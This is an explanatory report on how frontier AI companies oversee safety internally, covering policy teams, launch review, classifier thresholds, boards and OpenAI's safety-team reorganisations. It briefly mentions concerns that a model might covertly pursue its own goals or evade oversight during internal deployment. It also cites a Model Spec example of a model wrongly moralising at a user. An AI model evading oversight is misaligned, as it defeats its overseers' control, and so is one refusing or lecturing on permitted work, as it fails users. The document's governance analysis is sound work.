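# Internal oversight of safety at frontier AI companies: policy teams, launch review and boards

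## Who decides what an AI model may do and when it is released

Internal oversight of AI safety is a company's work to check its own AI models and products for possible harm, before and after their release. It matters most at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies largely decide for themselves what their models may do, when to release them and which safeguards to apply. A safeguard is a measure that enforces a rule, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, checking users' ages or having staff investigate suspicious accounts. Law has begun to shape the procedure for these decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, describes how the company intends to meet a California statute and a European Union code of practice,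 but OpenAI itself still judges whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

A company has advantages in overseeing itself. Its staff know the model better than outsiders do, and they can examine unreleased versions and incident records that the company would hesitate to share. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, pointed out that outside auditors may lack context and usually see only a snapshot. He also listed selfish reasons for care, since accidents and misuse can hurt the business, lead to lawsuits and damage the company's reputation. But the company also earns revenue from launching the model and fears that a rival will launch first. Some safety policies promise a pause when safeguards fall short, but a pause is extremely costly. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that the people involved have strong incentives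 to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Secrecy makes that conclusion hard to check, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected competition to push companies towards keeping their best models to themselves. OpenAI conceded part of the point in a 2026 policy paper, writing that how society manages frontier risks should be decided by representative government, "not by private companies acting alone".

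Some developers are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Directors may put that purpose ahead of some profit, but they decide how to balance the two, and the legal form does not create a safety reviewer inside the company.

### One feature, from proposal to release

A hypothetical company has a chatbot that answers only in text. Its product leadership, the executives responsible for features, growth and launch dates, proposes a voice feature that talks with users and remembers what they said the week before. They expect it to bring people back more often, and they set a tentative launch date three months away. The feature will run on a new model that nobody outside the company has used.

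The proposal goes to the product policy team, which writes the rules for what people may do with the company's AI products and how the products should behave, and helps design the enforcement. The team has to settle what the proposal left open: whether a fourteen-year-old may use the voice, whether it may play a romantic partner, what it should do when a user mentions suicide, and what it may remember about the user's friends, who have not consented.

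Safeguard engineers then try to enforce these answers. They adjust the model's training, add an age check, build a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into permitted and forbidden) and measure how often each safeguard fails. The results tend to force a choice between a strict classifier that blocks harmless conversations and a loose one that lets more forbidden ones through. How strict to make it is partly a policy question, so the work goes back and forth between the engineers and the policy team.

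The next step is launch review, the internal process that examines a model or feature and recommends whether to release it. Because the voice runs on a new model, the reviewers also apply the company's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, handles that part under the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said in April 2025 that the group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

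In the imagined company, the advice goes to the chief executive, who can accept it, ask for more work or overrule it. Disputes that the policy team and product leadership cannot settle also go to the chief executive. The board of directors would probably never discuss the voice feature itself, but a board can be involved in the release of a major new model. OpenAI (2025) reported that its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees major model releases and can delay one until the company has dealt with the safety concerns. A board may itself answer to a parent company, a controlling shareholder or, at Anthropic, a trust that elects most of the directors.

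### Use, release and internal deployment

The voice feature involves three separate decisions, which people often conflate in public debate. The company must decide what users may do with the feature, whether the model behind it is safe enough to release at all, and how its own staff may use that model before any customer can.

The product policy team ordinarily handles rules about use, and the company can tighten or relax them after launch. The release decision concerns the model itself and much graver harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four categories: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control over a model. The severe harms it addresses include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not cover whether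 a model's voice may flirt with a fourteen-year-old, so a model could easily pass this review and still have a feature that harms children. Even a well-drafted rule on flirting, meanwhile, would not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

The two decisions also rest on different kinds of evidence. To judge a release, OpenAI runs tests that indicate whether a model may have reached a new tier of risk. A low score can help rule out that tier, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it. The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools and techniques may reveal more later. People then consider the results alongside evidence from expert attackers and outside evaluators, and make what the company calls a holistic judgment. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI withholds the model until further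 safeguards reduce the risk. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

Internal deployment starts before public release. Stix and colleagues defined it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Inside the company, a model may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get, and staff may use it for AI research, including research on its successors. Stix and colleagues worried most about a model covertly pursuing its own goals while doing that research, and about a company accumulating power that nobody outside can see. In 2025 they judged that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, though they acknowledged that outsiders knew little about it.

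OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattack. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it was keeping its largest planned run on hold. No customer had access to these models. A launch review that began only as a release date approached would have come too late for either decision.

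OpenAI has also begun to treat these stages separately in its published policy. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different protections for each stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and defences against misuse and misalignment at scale once the public has access. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal deployment only in some cases, and then only for the risk that a model gets around its oversight mechanisms.

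### The three lines model

Most banks now use a scheme called the three lines model to decide who should check the people taking the risks. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) maintains the best-known version. Schuett found the model's origins obscure, but banking supervisors suggested something similar in 1999, and the model became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of the respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

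In the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA) Three Lines Model, the first line is the people who build and deliver the product and manage its risks. The second line is specialists who help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the risk controls work. The board oversees all three lines and decides how much risk the company will accept. The IIA reissued the model in July 2026 with boards as its main audience (IIA, *Statements of Position*) but kept the core structure (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*). Outsiders can add a further check. For example, in November 2026 OpenAI began letting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

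The table applies these definitions to the imagined company. Real companies differ, above all in who reports to whom.

| Body | Part in a launch | Place in the model | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product leadership | Proposes the feature and sets the date | First line | Chief executive |
| Safeguard engineers | Build and test the protections | First line | The executive they report to |
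| Product policy team | Writes the rules and challenges the design | First line when it decides, second when it advises | The executive it reports to, then the chief executive |
| Launch review | Examines the evidence and recommends | Second line | Chief executive |
| Chief executive | Decides, and settles disputes | Head of management, over both first and second lines | Board |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the process works | Third line | Nobody in management; it answers to the board |
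| Board | Oversees management and may intervene | Governing body, above the lines | Whoever elects or removes directors |

A product policy team is hard to assign to a single line. Schuett placed a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for compliance, and in the second if it only supports others, for instance by writing legal opinions. By that reasoning, a product policy team belongs in both, since it writes binding rules and also argues with the people who must follow them. The IIA treats the lines as roles that one team or even one person may combine. Schuett, however, observed that safety, ethics and policy teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and he thought AI companies should generally avoid giving them second-line duties.

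There is little evidence that the three lines model works. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns only internal audit. In a survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual risk. Critics of the model's record in banking have argued that first-line staff had incentives to put profit first, that second-line staff sat too close to them and often lacked the expertise to challenge them, and that several layers of checking can leave everyone assuming that somebody else is in charge. Schuett replied that much depends on how a company sets up the model. If so, assessing a company's oversight requires looking at what the people in each line can do, not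 only at whether the three lines exist.

### Independence, information, authority and resources

Whether an overseer can do the job depends on its independence, information, authority and resources. These criteria follow from the critics' complaints and from the IIA's conditions for internal audit, which include accountability to the board, unfettered access to people and data, and freedom from interference. No policy team or launch reviewer could fully meet those conditions, which are meant for auditors. The IIA says second-line roles are "never fully independent from management". For most of the bodies in the table, the question is therefore how far they meet each of the four criteria.

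An overseer's independence depends on who hires, pays and can dismiss them, and on whether they gain from the launch. If the head of product policy reports to the executive who promised the voice feature in three months, every objection goes to someone with a reason to reject it. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests managing the development of AI systems separately from their testing. Another remedy is to give a senior risk officer a direct line to the board. The IIA regards this as consistent with its model, and some regulators require it.

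Independent overseers can still lack information. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett described this as a principal-agent problem in which the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the people it supervises have the facts. His solution is for a risk officer to tell the board how large the risk is and for an auditor to tell it how far to trust that account. Launch reviewers can face the same problem. A reviewer who sees the average failure rate of the voice feature's filter, but not the rate for teenagers, may not realise that anything is missing.

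An overseer may have the authority only to advise, or it may also be able to delay or stop a deployment. OpenAI's SAG makes recommendations, whereas its SSC can delay a release. Advice can still influence decisions, particularly if an executive who rejects it must give reasons in writing. The scope of an overseer's authority also matters, since a body that can block only public releases cannot prevent internal deployment.

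Overseers need enough skilled staff. According to IIA's *Roles and Responsibilities of Governance* (2025), internal audit succeeds only if the board and senior management keep it properly resourced and competent. At an AI company, overseers also need computing power. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring of models in training and testing used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between tasks. Researchers and product teams could use those chips for other work. Overseers also need time. If the voice feature reaches launch review two days before its announced date, even a large and expert team can do little more than read the summary.

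## How a product policy team turns a rule into a safeguard

Product policy work centres on two documents. A usage policy states what people may do with a company's products, and the company can suspend customers who break it. A model specification describes how the model should behave, and engineers train and test the model against it. For the imagined voice feature, a ban on building romantic companions for children belongs in the usage policy because it applies to the developers who build on the model. An instruction not to play a romantic partner for a user under 18 belongs in the specification. These rules protect children only once engineers have trained the model, built the filters and tested both.

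### Who writes the documents

The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI publishes a dated list of changes since February 2021 but does not name the people who draft or approve them. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team designs the usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, so the people who write a rule work alongside those who enforce it. Anthropic does not say there who must approve changes. Google's counterpart is its Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, and Microsoft sets similar terms in a code of conduct for its AI services.

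OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises its model specification. Any employee can comment on the text or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final updates. Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications give input. OpenAI found that they could often reach consensus once they wrote the trade-offs down precisely. It did not say who decides when they can't, which would show how much power the policy staff have.

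OpenAI also states its own interests in its rules. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025) listed three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI acknowledged that these goals can conflict.

Both companies can also make exceptions to their usage policies. OpenAI may exempt partners case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor restrictions for some government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the potential harms. The public policies therefore don't fully describe what either company allows.

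### Spotting a harm and drafting the rule

A new rule usually starts with evidence of misuse, or with a new capability that seems open to misuse. Anthropic's investigators compare suspicious accounts with typical patterns of use and watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums. In the year before October 2026, they found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude, the company's model, to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explained that the existing policy already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which also covers people who build tools for such campaigns and people who plant misleading sites so that search engines and AI systems will draw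 answers from them.

The team then has to judge how serious the harm is. Anthropic considers five kinds of impact (physical, psychological, economic, societal and on individual autonomy), along with the likelihood and scale of misuse. The company describes this as a lens and not a formal grading system, so the team can't rely on a score to decide whether a concern becomes a rule. Two careful people could disagree about whether a voice product that says it missed the user is psychologically harmful or just friendly.

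The policy team first decides whether to ban a use or allow it with conditions. Anthropic bans weapons development outright but permits medical recommendations if a qualified person reviews them first and the patient knows that AI was involved. Much of the work then goes into borderline cases. The medical conditions do not apply to explaining how a treatment works, but they do apply to recommending a change of dose. Claude may help a patient understand a doctor's diagnosis as long as it does not add a new recommendation. An insurer may pay a claim in full without human review, but a person must review a reduced payment. These distinctions are specific enough for customers to build products around and for engineers to test.

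OpenAI uses examples to define how the model should behave in borderline cases. Each example gives a short prompt near an important boundary, usually with a compliant answer and a violating one. In one example, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, and the violating answer starts by asking the user to justify the business ethically. OpenAI considers a rule good if one reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking it.

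*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique of an earlier version of the Spec on the forum LessWrong, found that the Spec's examples were often "most convenient world" cases. Such easy examples settle little in practice. If a user tells the voice feature that she is fourteen and asks it to be her boyfriend, the right response is the same under almost any draft of the rule. It is harder to decide what should happen when a user who has never given an age mentions homework and asks a character in a long-running story for a kiss.

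Outside experts can help find such gaps. Specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health identify areas of concern for Anthropic, which then tests its models with difficult prompts in those areas. Before the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent users to an authoritative source. Prohibiting certain uses would not have helped, because the users had done nothing wrong.

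### Training targets and filter labels

Before engineers train a model on a policy, they must decide how firmly each part of it should hold. OpenAI sorts the instructions in its Model Spec by authority. The model must follow hard rules whatever a developer or user requests, but a request can override defaults, such as tone. This classification matters because a developer could switch off "no romantic role play with minors" if it were only a default.

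The rule then becomes a training target, a description of the answers that training should make more likely. Anthropic's Safeguards staff discuss these targets with the teams that fine-tune Claude. When tests reveal a problem, the teams can change the reward model (a program that scores answers during training) or the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives). A target can include responses other than refusal. For example, Anthropic consulted ThroughLine, an organisation that provides online crisis support, so that Claude would learn to respond with some nuance to people who talk about self-harm instead of declining to engage.

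Training sometimes fails, so companies add classifiers. To produce the labels a classifier needs, people or other models read sample conversations and mark each one as permitted or forbidden under written instructions. If two labellers keep disagreeing about the same kind of conversation, the rule may be at fault, and the draft goes back to the policy team. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, which the company either prompts or trains for the task. Anthropic can run several at once, each to detect a different harm.

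The team also has to decide what happens when a filter flags something. Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. A filter may also catch more than the rule forbids. Anthropic tells users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they broke the policy, and it runs programmes that let vetted cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. The rule and the filter therefore need to change together. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* changed both to address attempts to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

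### Setting the threshold: the case of age prediction

A classifier typically produces a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the safeguard takes effect. In OpenAI's age-prediction system, which began rolling out to ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026, that choice affects which users have their content restricted. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. When the system estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and several other kinds of content. An adult restricted by mistake can have the limits removed by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside identity-checking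 company.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at times mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of cases. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of the report, put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week. At that rate, ChatGPT could have treated about 12 million minors as adults.

That is an upper estimate, because the error rate applied only "at times". Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up also get the protections automatically, so the system does not have to guess their age. If, for illustration, half of the 100 million had given their real age and the 12% applied only to the rest, the total would fall to 6 million. OpenAI replied, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, that its system performs to industry standards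 and that no such system will ever be completely foolproof. Both points may be true, but at this scale even a 1% error rate could affect a million children.

The 12% figure covers only one of the two possible mistakes. As the system spread, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that it was tagging some adults as teenagers, and that these adults resented giving up private information to correct the mistake. A company can reduce either kind of mistake by accepting more of the other.

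To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose 100 million minors and 700 million adults use the service each week, and the system estimates the probability that each account's owner is under 18. It puts accounts at or above a chosen threshold into the teen version, so a lower threshold is stricter.

| Threshold (all figures invented) | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
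|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 million | 14 million |
| 20% | 6 million | 28 million |
| 5% | 2 million | 63 million |

Moving the threshold from 50% to 20% protects 6 million more minors and restricts 14 million more adults, or a little over two adults for each minor. Moving it from 20% to 5% protects another 4 million minors and restricts another 35 million adults, or almost nine for each minor. The ratio rises because the minors the system still misses look more and more like adults.

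The probability threshold for giving an account the teen version depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose the company considers it *k* times worse to treat a minor as an adult than to treat an adult as a minor. If an account has probability *p* of belonging to a minor, the expected harm is *p* × *k* for the adult version and 1 − *p* for the teen version. The teen version is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). A threshold of 50% therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad, while 20% implies that treating a minor as an adult is four times worse, and 5% that it is nineteen times worse. Engineers can measure how accurate the probabilities are, but they can't determine what *k* should be by measurement.

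The choice also costs money. OpenAI shows no advertisements in the teen version, so it loses advertising revenue and annoys a customer each time it places an adult there by mistake. If one in twenty of the wrongly restricted adults in the table left the service rather than prove their age, the company would lose 0.7 million users at the loosest setting and about 3.2 million at the strictest. A policy lead may therefore want 5% and a growth executive 50%, even if they agree completely about the test results.

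OpenAI's stated rule is to default to the safer experience when it is not confident about someone's age. Engineers also need to know how much confidence is enough, but OpenAI announced the rule without giving a threshold or an error rate. Better signals can reduce both the number of minors treated as adults and the number of adults treated as minors. A quick way to correct mistakes also reduces the burden of a strict threshold on adults, though age verification is not available for every account, according to OpenAI's help page.

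### Testing before launch

Before releasing a new model, Anthropic tests it on clear violations of the usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the answers, and people check the grading. Anthropic sometimes changes a product because of these tests. When it evaluated a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. Before the launch, it built new detection methods and added the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

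OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec with a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. Compliance has improved over successive models, which OpenAI attributes mostly to real progress and in small part to having measured older models against newer rules. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that it had also begun to publish tests of how its models handle self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content under its standards for teenagers. These tests assess the answers a model gives under the teen rules, so they would not reveal errors in age prediction. A model with a perfect score could still expose a fourteen-year-old to harmful content if the system had taken the child for an adult. To judge the whole safeguard, a launch reviewer would need the error rates for both the age prediction and the model's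 answers, preferably from the same kinds of users.

### Enforcement, appeals and revision

OpenAI used to enforce more of its policies before a product reached the public. In 2021 and 2022 its rules included detailed requirements for particular uses and a review process for applications built on its models. In November 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications and said it would use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. This made the service much easier to build on, but enforcement would often begin after someone had broken a rule.

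Monitoring can lead a company to withdraw a model as well as to punish a user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated tools had detected an increase in content flags. Anthropic's penalties for users range from a warning to limited access, suspension and termination of the account. Some abuse is visible only in aggregate, since each post in an influence operation may look innocent, so Anthropic uses models to summarise individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns across an account.

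Automated enforcement will penalise some people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has made a mistake, and the age check offers a more specialised form of appeal. Appeals also give the policy team evidence about its rule. If most appeals against a certain kind of block turn out to be justified, the threshold may be too strict or the definition too broad. Appeals are less likely to reveal the opposite error, because a teenager who wrongly receives the adult version has little reason to complain.

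The team then revises the text. OpenAI's release notes list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and three of them bear on the voice feature. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which rule out immersive sexualised or violent role play. By August 2026 the text was stricter, saying that ChatGPT should not use romantic language at all with teenagers, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

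Rules can also become looser. Anthropic revises its usage policy every year, and Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the November 2026 version dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off the list of high-risk uses. A looser rule may correct an earlier one that blocked too much legitimate work, so the direction of a change is weak evidence of its quality. It would help to know what evidence prompted the change and who argued against it, but companies seldom publish either.

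### Where the chain breaks

Some rules are too vague to enforce consistently. Since November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that, when the company announced the rule, it said it meant only extreme cases and exempted ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. The policy entry contains none of these limits. A labeller with only the entry to go on would have to guess whether an hour of insults from a tired programmer was needless, and the guess would become the rule in practice. There is a case for leaving some room for judgement, since a team cannot foresee every form of cruelty, and OpenAI doubts that explicit rules can ever capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. But whoever writes the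 labels or sets the threshold then makes that judgement.

Other rules are clear but have little enforcement behind them. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review medical recommendations before they reach a patient, but the review happens inside a customer's business, where Anthropic ordinarily cannot see whether the doctor read the output or just clicked "approve". OpenAI's rule against automating high-stakes decisions without human review has the same weakness. Companies' promises about their own conduct have a similar gap. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to optimise answers for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. No filter on users' conversations could detect a breach. Somebody would have to examine what the company rewards in training and how product leadership measures success, and that is awkward to raise when executives want a voice feature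 because it brings people back more often.

Even where a safeguard exists, outsiders may be unable to tell how much it does. Claude can end an abusive conversation, for example, but Goa found no published figures on how often this happens. Model behaviour can also fall behind the written rule. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it acknowledges that training may lag behind the text or produce behaviour inconsistent with it. Until training catches up, a reader could easily mistake a planned protection for a working one.

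A company can also do this work in the wrong order. If executives announce a feature before the policy team has settled the rules, the launch date is already public and the classifier may not improve much in the time left. It is then easiest to change the threshold, the definition of a violation or the acceptable error rate. OpenAI took this risk in October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The company was still building its age-prediction system, as it told Fortune (2025), and it added its principles for teenagers to the Model Spec two months later. Those principles tightened the rules for minors, so a late rule is not always a weak one. In this case, OpenAI changed the date. It had planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but in early March it postponed the feature indefinitely, citing other priorities, internal concerns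 and technical problems.

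## Where policy and safety teams sit in the company

A company can place its policy and safety teams under product, research, legal, public affairs or the chief executive. The choice matters because a policy lead who wants, for example, a stricter age threshold than the growth executive does will eventually need someone senior to support her, and the natural person is her manager. Outsiders often learn where these teams sit only when a journalist obtains a memo.

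### What a manager controls

Whoever manages the policy team normally decides its members' pay, how many people it can hire and which meetings it attends. In the imagined voice feature example, each possible manager brings different knowledge and different pressures.

A policy team under product leadership would hear about a new feature early enough to change its design, but the executive who promised the feature in three months would also write the policy lead's performance review. A team under research would see a new model during training and could ask for changes to the training itself, though it might not hear until late that the product remembers what users say about their friends. The legal department is a safer place from which to object, because lawyers seldom have launch targets. However, they are trained to look for liability, and a voice feature that makes a lonely adult lonelier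 may not break any law. Public affairs staff are good at predicting what will embarrass the company, but they may hear about a product only when there is something to announce. A team that reports to the chief executive has the shortest route to the person who settles disputes, but the chief executive has little time for any one team and also wants the launch.

A team's position in the company does not determine whether it can block a launch. A company could give a veto to a team deep inside the research division, or let a team that reports to the chief executive only advise. Still, a manager who sets a team's budget can discourage it from using its veto, and an adviser whom the chief executive trusts may rarely need a veto.

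Interviews with practitioners suggest that such pressures are common. Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations about responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, accountability and similar concerns. Interviewees said that organisations acted mainly when the press or regulators pushed them, and that unclear roles left some work without a team responsible for it. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about 25 technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and they found ethics hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on, and people who raised concerns often did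 so at some personal risk.

Both studies used semi-structured interviews, in which researchers prepare questions but follow up freely. This method is good for finding out how a problem arises but poor for measuring how common it is, because the samples are small and people who agree to discuss ethics at work may be more frustrated than their colleagues. Neither study compared similar companies with different reporting lines, so the interviews can't show that moving a team would have changed a product. The studies are also old for this subject. Rakova and colleagues published theirs before ChatGPT existed, and both groups of interviewees worked on AI ethics broadly, not on whether to release a frontier model.

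### Who reports to whom

OpenAI is the best-documented case. Until March 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, oversaw the safety and security teams directly. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps 'Spud' AI Model* that he had given this up to focus on supply chains, data centres and raising capital. According to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a commentary on that report, safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president.

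Brockman was soon also running the product teams. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported in April that he would run them while Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, was on leave. He kept them when she stepped down in July.

The safety teams moved again that month. Maxwell Zeff, a WIRED reporter who saw Chen's memo to staff, wrote that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title changed from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, and by August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety.

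| OpenAI team | Reports to | Date of the latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Greg Brockman, president | July 2026 |
| Safety systems | Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | July 2026 |
| Leads for cyber, biological and chemical, and AI self-improvement risks | Saachi Jain, head of safety | August 2026 |
| Security | Greg Brockman, president | March 2026 |
| Product policy | Unclear | None |

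Zeff did not name Glaese's manager, but it is probably Chen, who announced her new role and was already responsible for safety. If so, more managers now separate OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk from the chief executive, Altman. A December 2025 job listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025) placed the head of preparedness inside Safety Systems. At that time, Heidecke was apparently the only manager between the company's most senior specialist in catastrophic risk and Altman. By August 2026 there were probably three, Jain, Glaese and Chen. Each of them could strengthen a warning before passing it up, but could also soften or delay it.

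OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can bypass this reporting chain because it advises the company's leadership directly. However, its members are OpenAI staff with their own managers and budgets.

OpenAI dismissed the head of its product policy team in early 2026, and it is unclear who the team reports to now. Zeff's account of the July memo concerned the safety teams, which a company can keep separate from product policy. Glaese's new role is therefore weak evidence of who would settle an argument over romantic role play in the voice feature.

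Less is known about reporting lines at the other developers. In April 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that the company was moving its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where the models are built. Meta had broken up its own Responsible AI team in November 2023 and sent most of its members to work on generative AI. Both companies moved specialists closer to the engineers, as OpenAI later did, but these moves happened too long ago to show who reports to whom in December 2026. Anthropic's account of its Safeguards team lists the kinds of specialist who write and enforce the usage policy, but does not name the executive they report to. The reporting lines at xAI are also unclear.

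### How OpenAI reorganised its safety teams

OpenAI once had a single trust and safety division. Its head, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and by December the company had stopped looking for a successor. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) describes the three teams that replaced it. Safety Systems worked on deploying advanced models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on assessing the safety of the company's models. Of the three, only Safety Systems has clearly kept its name and its place in the company since then.

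OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. The remaining members joined broader research efforts, as Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI had pledged the team 20% of the company's computing power. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported two years after the dissolution that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

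The number of people working on long-term safety was falling too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that about 30 staff had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks) and that only about 16 remained by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team after its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

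OpenAI's Mission Alignment team was a smaller loss. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved all seven of the team's employees to other teams and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". OpenAI confirmed the change and called it part of a routine reorganisation, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. The team's job was to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone and to remind colleagues of it, so closing the team probably did not remove a check on any launch.

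The Preparedness team was closer to the release decision, and its leadership kept changing. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to a research role on reasoning. The company called it a bigger role, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked much less prominent. A former senior employee found the move especially alarming and told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any real power.

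His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 to work on healthcare applications. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the company had put all governance of it under the SAG. Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, under a system of one-year terms meant to combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Spreading out the work may have made it harder for employees to follow. Another former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures had been very siloed, and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised". People interviewed by Ali and colleagues had complained of something similar after reorganisations at other technology companies.

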